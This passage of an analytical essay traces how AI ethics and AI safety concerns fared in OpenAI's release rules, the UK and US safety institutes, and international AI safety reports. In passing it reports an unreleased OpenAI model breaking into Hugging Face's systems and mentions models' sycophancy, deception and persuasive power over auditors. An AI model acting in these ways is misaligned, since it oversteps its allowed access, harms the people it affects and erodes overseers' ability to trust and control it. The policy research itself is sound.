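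Outside researchers have confirmed part of this. A study involving City University of New York and King's College London, cited by Digital Trends, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or unhealthy dependence. In the same month, however, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The findings are compatible, since a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still be unsuitable for teenagers.

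It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from sociotechnical research. The *Wall Street Journal* linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting. Such links don't establish that the conversations caused the deaths, but at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o followed, and OpenAI withdrew the model. The lawsuits gave the company a strong reason to use the measures of reliance that the research had provided. OpenAI might have changed less without the lawsuits, and its response might have been cruder, or aimed only at crisis conversations, without the research.

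Work on emotional reliance brings the subjects of AI ethics and AI safety closer together. It examines harm that AI may be doing to people now, as ethics researchers had demanded, and models' tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, which alignment researchers want to train out. But it covers only part of AI ethics. Neither the Anthropic study nor the OpenAI trial was designed to measure the harms that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had listed in 2023, such as the exploitation of workers.

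### Which harms can hold up a release

Weidinger and colleagues argued that testing "must have real consequences". They argued that results should reach decision-makers in time to affect a decision, and that testing teams should be well staffed and separate from the people who build the model. OpenAI's published rules show for which harms test results reach the company's decision-makers in time.

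The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, from 2023, concerned catastrophic risk and was meant to determine when it is safe to continue developing or deploying a model. The April 2025 revision has three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in one of them triggers requirements. For example, a model rated High for biology and chemistry needs tighter security, and it needs safeguards against misuse before public release.

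| Harm | Where OpenAI deals with it | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Preparedness Framework | Required security controls, and misuse safeguards before public release |
| Cyberattack | Preparedness Framework | Required safeguards; in 2026, paused training as well |
| Self-improving AI | Preparedness Framework | Required responses at High and Critical |
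| Manipulation | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Nothing under the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories |
| Emotional reliance and mental health | System card addendum | Published scores, and changes to models already in use |
| Bias | System cards, in varying detail | Published scores, where there are any |

The first group of rules has affected training at OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the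 company's first, which meant that stronger safeguards were needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the revised framework didn't specify the response to Critical models, and OpenAI was rewriting the document again by the time it had one. Still, a test result stopped work worth a great deal of money, and there is no comparable case involving bias.

OpenAI attributes the difference to how it selects risks. It wanted *Our updated Preparedness Framework* to have "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability counts only if the danger it brings is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

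These criteria exclude much of AI ethics before any testing begins. If a bank's chatbot steers women towards smaller loans, the harm is plausible, measurable and, for some applicants, severe. But banks discriminated long before chatbots, and a court can order compensation, so the harm is neither new nor irreversible. The same problem applies to harms that build up slowly, because each disruption in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would probably fail the novelty or immediacy criterion if OpenAI assessed it separately.

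There is a practical case for a short list. Every language model has some bias, so a rule against releasing biased models would block all of them, whereas a model either can or can't carry out most of a cyberattack. A developer can also correct a biased model after release but can't recall a pathogen. These reasons justify treating the harms differently, but not leaving the more familiar ones without any threshold. A company could, for instance, refuse to release a model that treats any group markedly worse than the previous model did, which wouldn't require agreement on how discrimination compares with extinction.

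The 2025 revision had critics on the safety side too. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the change, with some praising the clearer categories and others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raising concerns. So the complaint that a laboratory's release rules are too weak comes from people worried about catastrophic risk as well as people worried about discrimination.

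Manipulation has partly returned to OpenAI's risk frameworks through the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, the framework covers manipulation alongside cyber risks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Testers can assess manipulation properly only by studying people, so its inclusion is a gain for the sociotechnical approach, but legislators and regulators probably deserve more of the credit than OpenAI's researchers do.

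OpenAI also writes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values, including human agency, care and minimising harm, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company said its current models did not yet fully live up to these values. Such rules may do more for ordinary users than a release threshold, but a company can still sell a model that breaks them.

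### What the companies report

Harms that can't block a release might still get attention through published test results, since a poor score could embarrass a company or put off customers. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how thoroughly 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, covered seven kinds of social impact. Scores ran from 0 (nothing) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (concrete results) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the test). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The table gives the average scores of three large laboratories' own reports.

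| Company | Bias | Hateful or violent content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.51 |

Google's lead is consistent with its researchers' part in developing sociotechnical testing, but it may also reflect that the company is older and larger than the other two. The trend is less encouraging for all three. Reuel and colleagues found that individual developers, including Google and Anthropic, tended to report less on social impacts with newer models. Across all developers, the average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter, so the decline may not be permanent, though that figure covers only 11 models.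 Environmental reporting dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023 and had not recovered two years later. The framework that Weidinger and colleagues published around the time this drop began evidently did not prevent it.

The scores measure only what a developer publishes, so a company that tests carefully for bias but keeps the results private scores zero. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects that depend on how people use a system, such as trust and inequality, so progress on emotional reliance would not appear in their figures. The laboratories may have done more at the human interaction layer while reporting less about bias.

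In anonymous interviews, ten people who work for developers gave technical, commercial and political reasons for the gaps. One said that bias depends heavily on context and that no proper tests for it exist, and another said that new tests take time to design. Companies test hard for hateful content because it can damage their reputation, and one interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business measures or "if regulation forces us". The same person said of bias, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay."

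Technical difficulty can't fully explain the gaps in reporting on environmental impact, because developers used to report it and then stopped. Reuel and colleagues also conclude that some gaps reflect real difficulty and others a choice. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias themselves, but they depend on the company to disclose energy use and data workers' pay. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour at all.

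### Teams

By 2026, the team cuts that Lazar and Nelson had criticised in 2023 may have extended to work on catastrophic risk. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team had assessed the most severe risks from the company's models, and its work on biological and cyber risks reportedly went to other groups. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recorded that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

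If the newspaper was right, the change could be harmless or even useful, because specialists who work alongside a model's developers may hear of problems sooner. But it would also weaken the separation between testers and developers that Weidinger and colleagues thought necessary, and it would do so in the part of OpenAI's safety work that had the most power to stop a release.

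## Did government institutes cover both kinds of harm?

Governments could in principle do the testing that companies had little reason to do, especially testing of AI's effects on society. Around the time of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. At first, the British institute's list of things to test included both discrimination and loss of control. By the summer of 2025, neither institute's list included discrimination.

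### The British remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing: abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The government promised to develop "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks, and suggested the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. But the institute was not a regulator, so a company could still release a model that did badly on any of these tests.

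Within three months, the description no longer mentioned bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that its first major project was "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". He described the societal testing as finding out how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for at home and at work. He did not mention bias or discrimination. These were examples, so he may not have meant to exclude anything, but he did name specific abilities when he discussed misuse, namely chemical, biological and cyber.

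A year later, a different government publicly narrowed the institute's focus. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Fortune (2025) reported that it was also dropping AI-fuelled disinformation, but the announcement doesn't mention disinformation, and the renamed institute went on to fund research on it.

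Kyle gave security and growth as his reasons, arguing that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the government to deal with its dangers. In a letter to a select committee chair, published by UK Parliament (2025), he added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also maintained that little was changing. In the written statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He said his department dealt with those matters elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported sociotechnical solutions to bias.

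The claim about priorities doesn't fit the founding paper, in which ministers had made biased outputs and systemic discrimination a subject for early tests. It fits Hogarth's plan of February 2024 much better. The founding paper had also named the Ada Lovelace Institute as one of the research bodies whose work the tests would build on. Michael Birtwistle, who works there, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge is only a partial answer, because it supports remedies for bias and can't replace a team that tests companies' models before release.

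The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, sets out six areas of risk. The table compares it with the two earlier documents.

| Harm | Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing plan, February 2024 | Research agenda, after the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, under autonomous systems | Named, under autonomous systems |
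| Manipulation and persuasion | Named | Effects on people who interact with AI | Named, under human influence |
| Disruption of work and institutions | Democracy and trust in institutions | What people use AI for | Named, under societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Not named | Not among the six areas |

The institute chooses its subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on it. The emphasis on advanced AI, like OpenAI's criteria for its Preparedness Framework, makes discrimination less likely to qualify, because simple software can cause it too.

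### Whom the institute hired and funded

The institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023. She came from the AI ethics side. Computer Weekly noted that she had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. By February 2024 she no longer held the post. Hogarth wrote that the institute would find other ways to work with her, partly so that she could continue her own projects, and he did not suggest there had been a disagreement.

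Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, led the work on societal impacts. The other research directors were Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher. Hogarth measured recruitment mainly by the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. Ten years spent studying discrimination in welfare software would probably not have counted toward that total.

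The institute's grants reached a wider range of people. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it announced a programme on "systemic AI safety", meaning work on the risks of using AI throughout society. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the AI Security Institute wrote that the field "draws upon sociotechnical AI research", citing Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper. A project to make a model's answers more accurate was out of scope, but a project to help people trust genuine content when AI is often unreliable was in scope. This is fairly direct evidence that sociotechnical research influenced what a government paid for.

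The programme began with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. The winners listed in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* include Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, whose project is about workplaces, and a team at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin studying "ethically informed socio-technical safety" in the public sector. Other projects examine disinformation during security incidents, AI systems that can tell where a photograph was taken, and whether AI agents learn to collude.

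The programme funded both risk training for union workers and decision theory, a rare combination, and it probably did more than the institute's hiring to bring in people from outside AI safety. Still, none of the winning projects has "bias", "discrimination" or "fairness" in its title. Titles are weak evidence, since a project on AI in hospitals or local government may well examine unequal treatment. The institute had also invited such work, at least in passing, by listing "the reinforcement of societal biases" among the risks of AI in emergency services.

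In March 2026 the institute awarded £27 million to 60 projects on alignment, according to an article on a grants website (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). That is nearly seven times the initial £4 million for systemic safety. The comparison overstates the British government's preference for alignment, because some of the £27 million came from other governments and companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI.

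### The social research that continued

The institute kept studying how AI affects people after it changed its name in 2025. Its human influence team runs laboratory studies of manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, and influence that users don't notice. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. In 2025 the institute also started work on societal resilience, for which researchers planned to use interviews, case studies and field observation to find out how organisations use AI, especially where the people affected can't control it or consent to it. This is close to what Lazar and Nelson asked for in 2023.

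The most ambitious study of this kind, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. These included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the AI systems or humans tried to persuade. Summerfield supervised the team, the institute supported the study, and several of the researchers worked there.

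In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI or a human then tried to persuade them in a typed conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, and they rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and the third column shows the shift relative to the control group.

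| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, later | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

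The debaters included four world champions, and they had picked the issues themselves. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's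 claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had worn off by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments responded to a follow-up five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to long, paid text conversations with strangers, which few political campaigns could arrange. The study is strong evidence about persuasion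 in such conversations but much weaker evidence about elections.

Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to the AI safety worry that a misaligned AI might sway the people who audit it. They also connect them to the AI ethics worry that companies building persuasive systems might gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. The institute could therefore drop bias as a subject and still work on some others that matter to AI ethics. It tended to keep subjects where a more capable model is more dangerous, as appears to be the case with persuasion.

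### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI assigned it to develop tests and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, according to Biometric Update. Outside partners in the institute's consortium signed a research agreement with NIST that listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, so the agreement included the vocabulary of both fields.

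In early March 2025 NIST sent the partners a new version of the agreement without any of the three terms. NIST instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material, which both sides of the quarrel over the pause letter had wanted. The two press accounts concern the same document, so they aren't independent confirmation. The agreement's wording also doesn't show how much fairness research the partners had been doing, or how much of it stopped.

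On 3 June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave no examples. The center was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list included neither discrimination nor loss of control over American systems, which is a central concern of AI safety. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission,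 which describes the security tests reasonably well but the rest of the remit poorly.

The administration was still interested in bias, but it treated some efforts to make AI fairer as a source of it. In July President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which the order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion, Michigan Public (2025) reported. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said. His AI plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, according to Brookings. Under the earlier agreement, NIST had wanted its partners to have skills in fairness.

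### Whether politics was to blame

The institutes may have joined the two agendas until politicians separated them, or concerns from AI ethics may have been marginal from the beginning and so easy to drop. The first explanation fits the American case, where a new administration removed the language of both fields within weeks of taking office, gave openly political reasons, and then extended the policy to government purchasing. But the American case doesn't show how much work on fairness the institute would have done if it had been left alone.

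In Britain the second reading is more convincing. Bias was already missing from Hogarth's testing plan a year before the renaming, and the one research director with a background in AI ethics had already left. The Conservative government that had included bias in the founding paper was still in power when the plan came out. If Kyle was right that the institute's work wouldn't change, there can't have been much work on bias to stop. He had an obvious motive to play down the change, but Hogarth's plan supports his claim.

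Politics may still explain why the government announced the exclusion so bluntly. Days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration, as Fortune reported. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that ministers wanted to please Washington. The announcement did harm even if no project ended, because while discrimination was in the remit, critics such as Birtwistle could hold the government to its promise, and a later director could have hired people to carry it out.

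It is less clear whether institutes elsewhere narrowed in the same way. Canada and Australia each still had an "AI Safety Institute" in March 2026, when Cummings named both among the backers of the British alignment grants. So not every country dropped the word "safety", but the institutes' names and their support for alignment research don't show whether either one tests for discrimination.

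## Do the international scientific reports treat both kinds of harm together?

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit also agreed to support an international review of research on advanced AI. Three editions have appeared, the last two as the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and Britain's safety institute runs its secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The first two editions grouped bias and loss of control together as ways AI can malfunction. The third has no section on bias. It leaves that subject, and several others that matter to AI ethics, to a new United Nations panel.

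### How experts produce the report

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim work of 75 experts in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and credited 96 experts. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts.

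All three editions summarise existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and none recommends policies. A team of more than 30 writers drafted the 2026 edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute sent comments. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for the first two editions, but it isn't among the countries that the 2026 edition names.

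### Which harms stayed and which went

The table gives the headings under which each edition discusses risks, slightly shortened. An absent heading doesn't mean that the subject never comes up.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fake content; disinformation and manipulation; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
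| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Reliability | Product functionality | Reliability | Reliability |
| Labour | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market |
| Bias | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | None |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | None |
| Copyright | Copyright | Copyright | None |
| Environmental cost | Environment | Environment | None |
| Concentration of power | Market concentration; global AI divide | Market concentration; global AI research divide | None |
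| Human autonomy | None | None | Human autonomy |

The number of risk sections fell from 13 in the 2025 edition to eight in the 2026 edition, which dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration but kept those on misuse, loss of control, reliability and labour. The 2025 edition had already dropped the interim report's separate section on technical methods for making AI fairer, which discussed whether fairness in general-purpose systems was achievable at all. It kept the section on methods for protecting privacy. The fairness material may simply have moved to the section on bias, which grew from about two pages to about eight.

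Misuse and loss of control together took up about 41% of the pages on individual risks in each of the first two editions, and about two-thirds in the third. Their share rose because the third edition has fewer pages on other risks, while their own length stayed roughly the same, at 36 pages in 2025 and 34 in 2026. Misuse covers both catastrophic harms and harms to individuals, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, which also concern people in AI ethics.

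The labour section covers lost jobs and lower wages. The exploitation of workers, such as those who label data or moderate content for AI companies, has no heading of its own in any edition, although the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had raised it in 2023. The first two editions treated concentration of power mainly as an economic matter, in which a few companies dominate the market and a failure at one could affect everyone who relies on it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that it reviewed the concentration of power, but none of its eight risk sections is about that.

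The 2026 edition's new section on human autonomy partly makes up for the loss of several of the main subjects of AI ethics. It covers people who accept an AI system's answers without checking them, people whose critical thinking weakens as they rely on AI, and the small share of "AI companion" app users who become lonelier and less sociable. The laboratories' human interaction studies measure effects like these, so the subject suits sociotechnical research.

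### The reason for the narrower scope

Bengio explained the change in his foreword: "following extensive consultation, we have narrowed the scope to focus on 'emerging risks'". He meant risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He argued that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope would complement other work, including the UN panel's. According to a footnote in the same edition, the previous one "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

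Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park, which singled out risks at the frontier of AI. But the declaration also recognised fairness, accountability, privacy and human rights, as they acknowledge, so it would have supported the wider scope just as well.

The idea of an emerging risk doesn't fully explain which subjects stayed in the report. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now robust, yet they kept a section on it. AI's environmental impact would seem to qualify as an emerging risk, because it grows with the computing power that developers use for their largest models and nobody knows how far it will rise. Avoiding duplication is a sensible aim for a report that takes more than 100 people to produce, but the final list probably also reflects a view of which harms belong under the heading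 of safety.

Britain's institute had announced a year earlier that it would not work on bias, and it supplied nine of the 14 members of the 2026 secretariat. Its priorities may have influenced the report, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the writers, who controlled the text, gave a different reason.

### Whether the reports neglected bias

Roytburg and Miller, in the conclusion to their study of who publishes with whom, claim that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. The only such report they cite is the January 2025 edition, which doesn't support the claim. Its section on bias was about eight pages long, roughly two pages shorter than the section on loss of control and one page longer than the section on cyberattacks. The longest risk section, at about 11 pages, was on the environment. Page counts don't measure how well the report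 covered bias, but they make it hard to say that the report neglected it.

The claim describes the next edition much better than the 2025 edition. A reader who checked it against the 2025 edition alone would have concluded that the divide between the fields had narrowed in the international reports, but that conclusion would have been out of date a year later.

### Who wrote the report

People from both fields worked on all three editions. The 2025 writing group included Deborah Raji, known for her work on auditing algorithms; Hoda Heidari, who studies algorithmic fairness; and Sayash Kapoor, who, with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, has criticised exaggerated claims about AI. The senior advisers included Narayanan; Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on sociotechnical safety; and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 had distinguished his concerns from Timnit Gebru's. Raji, Heidari,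 Narayanan and Nelson had also contributed to the interim report, which came out only a year after the worst of the quarrel.

Contributors to the international report don't necessarily agree on its findings, whereas people who write a research paper together usually do. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text doesn't represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. The contributors also state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the interim report set aside space for "differing views". Because the report is partly meant to record disagreements, contributors can finish it without resolving any. The contributor lists also don't show who wrote what, so specialists in bias and in biological weapons may have drafted separate sections without editing each other's work.

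Shared authorship shows that prominent people from both fields were willing to put their names to a common summary of the evidence, which was not certain in 2023. But the author lists include only people who agreed to take part, and none of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors appears in any of them, either because nobody asked them or because they declined. There was also no edition before the quarrel, so the lists can't show whether such cooperation increased. Governments brought these people together. Nelson's involvement connects the report to the sociotechnical proposal, but nothing suggests that her essay led the others to join.

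Raji and Heidari were no longer among the writers in 2026, but their absence may not be connected with the removal of bias, since 15 of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group didn't return, including safety researchers such as Mantas Mazeika. Kapoor stayed, and Nelson and Narayanan stayed as advisers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had argued that smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, joined the writing group. One of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, had co-written the philosophical study that questioned whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The 2026 edition covered fewer subjects from AI ethics even though several of its contributors had studied how the two fields relate.

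### A system-safety criticism

Roytburg and Miller also write that the reports concentrate on technical control, and this claim has better support. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a critical response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, on 5 February 2025, about a week after the first full edition appeared. He judged the edition by the standards of system safety, a branch of engineering that takes a sociotechnical approach to hazards, as he had explained in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

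Dobbe's criticism starts with the glossary of the 2025 edition, which defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. That leaves out the user and the organisation around the software. The glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples that include misuse and costly malfunctions. Dobbe concedes that the examples point beyond the model, but he thinks the definitions hide possible remedies. If a hospital's software gives dangerous advice, the hospital could retrain its staff, change its procedures or stop using the software in emergencies, all without altering the system as the glossary defines it.

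He also accuses the writers of confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can identify people very accurately and still do serious harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Making a model more reliable therefore does not show that it is safe to use.

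The 2025 edition describes malfunctions as causing harm that users did not intend. Dobbe objects that developers can foresee a malfunction once it is known, so this description could shift the blame to people who had no means of preventing the harm. Researchers on accountability in AI ethics often raise the same objection. Dobbe also notes that the writers never explain how they chose their list of risks or whether it is complete.

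Much of this is persuasive, particularly on the definitions, but Dobbe goes too far when he calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". He argues that nobody fully understands how large models work, and that a model meant for every use has no particular setting in which engineers could check its safety. Yet his own aviation example shows that people can build a safe system around an unreliable component. His more modest advice, to use simpler models where lives depend on them, follows better from his argument. He also credits the report for recommending system safety approaches at the start of its chapter on managing risk, though he regrets that the executive summary omits them.

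Bengio and his co-writers do not seem to have published a reply, but the next edition moved somewhat closer to Dobbe's position. Shalaleh Rismani, who had worked with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems, became one of its core writers, and Dobbe himself was an informal reviewer. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management" and gained a section on societal resilience, which covers measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure so that a society can absorb the failures that safeguards don't prevent. The writers stressed that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, which is a main argument for sociotechnical testing. They also explained their choice of risks, though only briefly.

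These changes show that a report can become more sociotechnical in its approach while giving less attention to discrimination, though they don't prove that Dobbe persuaded anyone. Lazar and Nelson had proposed the approach as a way to connect the two fields, but writers can apply it to cyberattacks and chatbots without covering the subjects of AI ethics.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. So when Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope partly because of the UN panel, the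 panel was only just starting work.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other members, including Heidari, had worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's mandate covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and it informs policy without prescribing it, as that report does. Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July.

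The panel members treat the two kinds of harm together more fully than the 2026 safety report does. They discuss discrimination, privacy, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, as well as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. They also class bias and loss of control together as alignment problems, which they say arise when an AI system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. Their other prominent examples are deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Harding and Kirk-Giannini had similarly argued for treating hate speech and bomb-making instructions as one problem.

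In at least one place, the panel members go beyond listing both kinds of harm in a shared category and use one field's concern to explain the other's. Developers train their models mostly on text in a few widely used languages, which AI ethics researchers see as unfair to people who speak other languages. The panel members add that models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local conditions. For example, a safeguard designed around credit card fraud in English might miss a scam in an East African language that uses mobile phone payments. The unequal treatment therefore weakens safety, so someone who cared only about misuse would still have a reason to fix it.

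The panel members also commit to more than the safety report's contributors do, because they affirm broad agreement with the findings, though none has to endorse every point. Since the members include Heidari and Bengio, this is somewhat stronger evidence of common ground than a contributor list with a disclaimer. It doesn't show agreement on priorities, because the members don't rank the risks and say only that they chose some of the most pressing.

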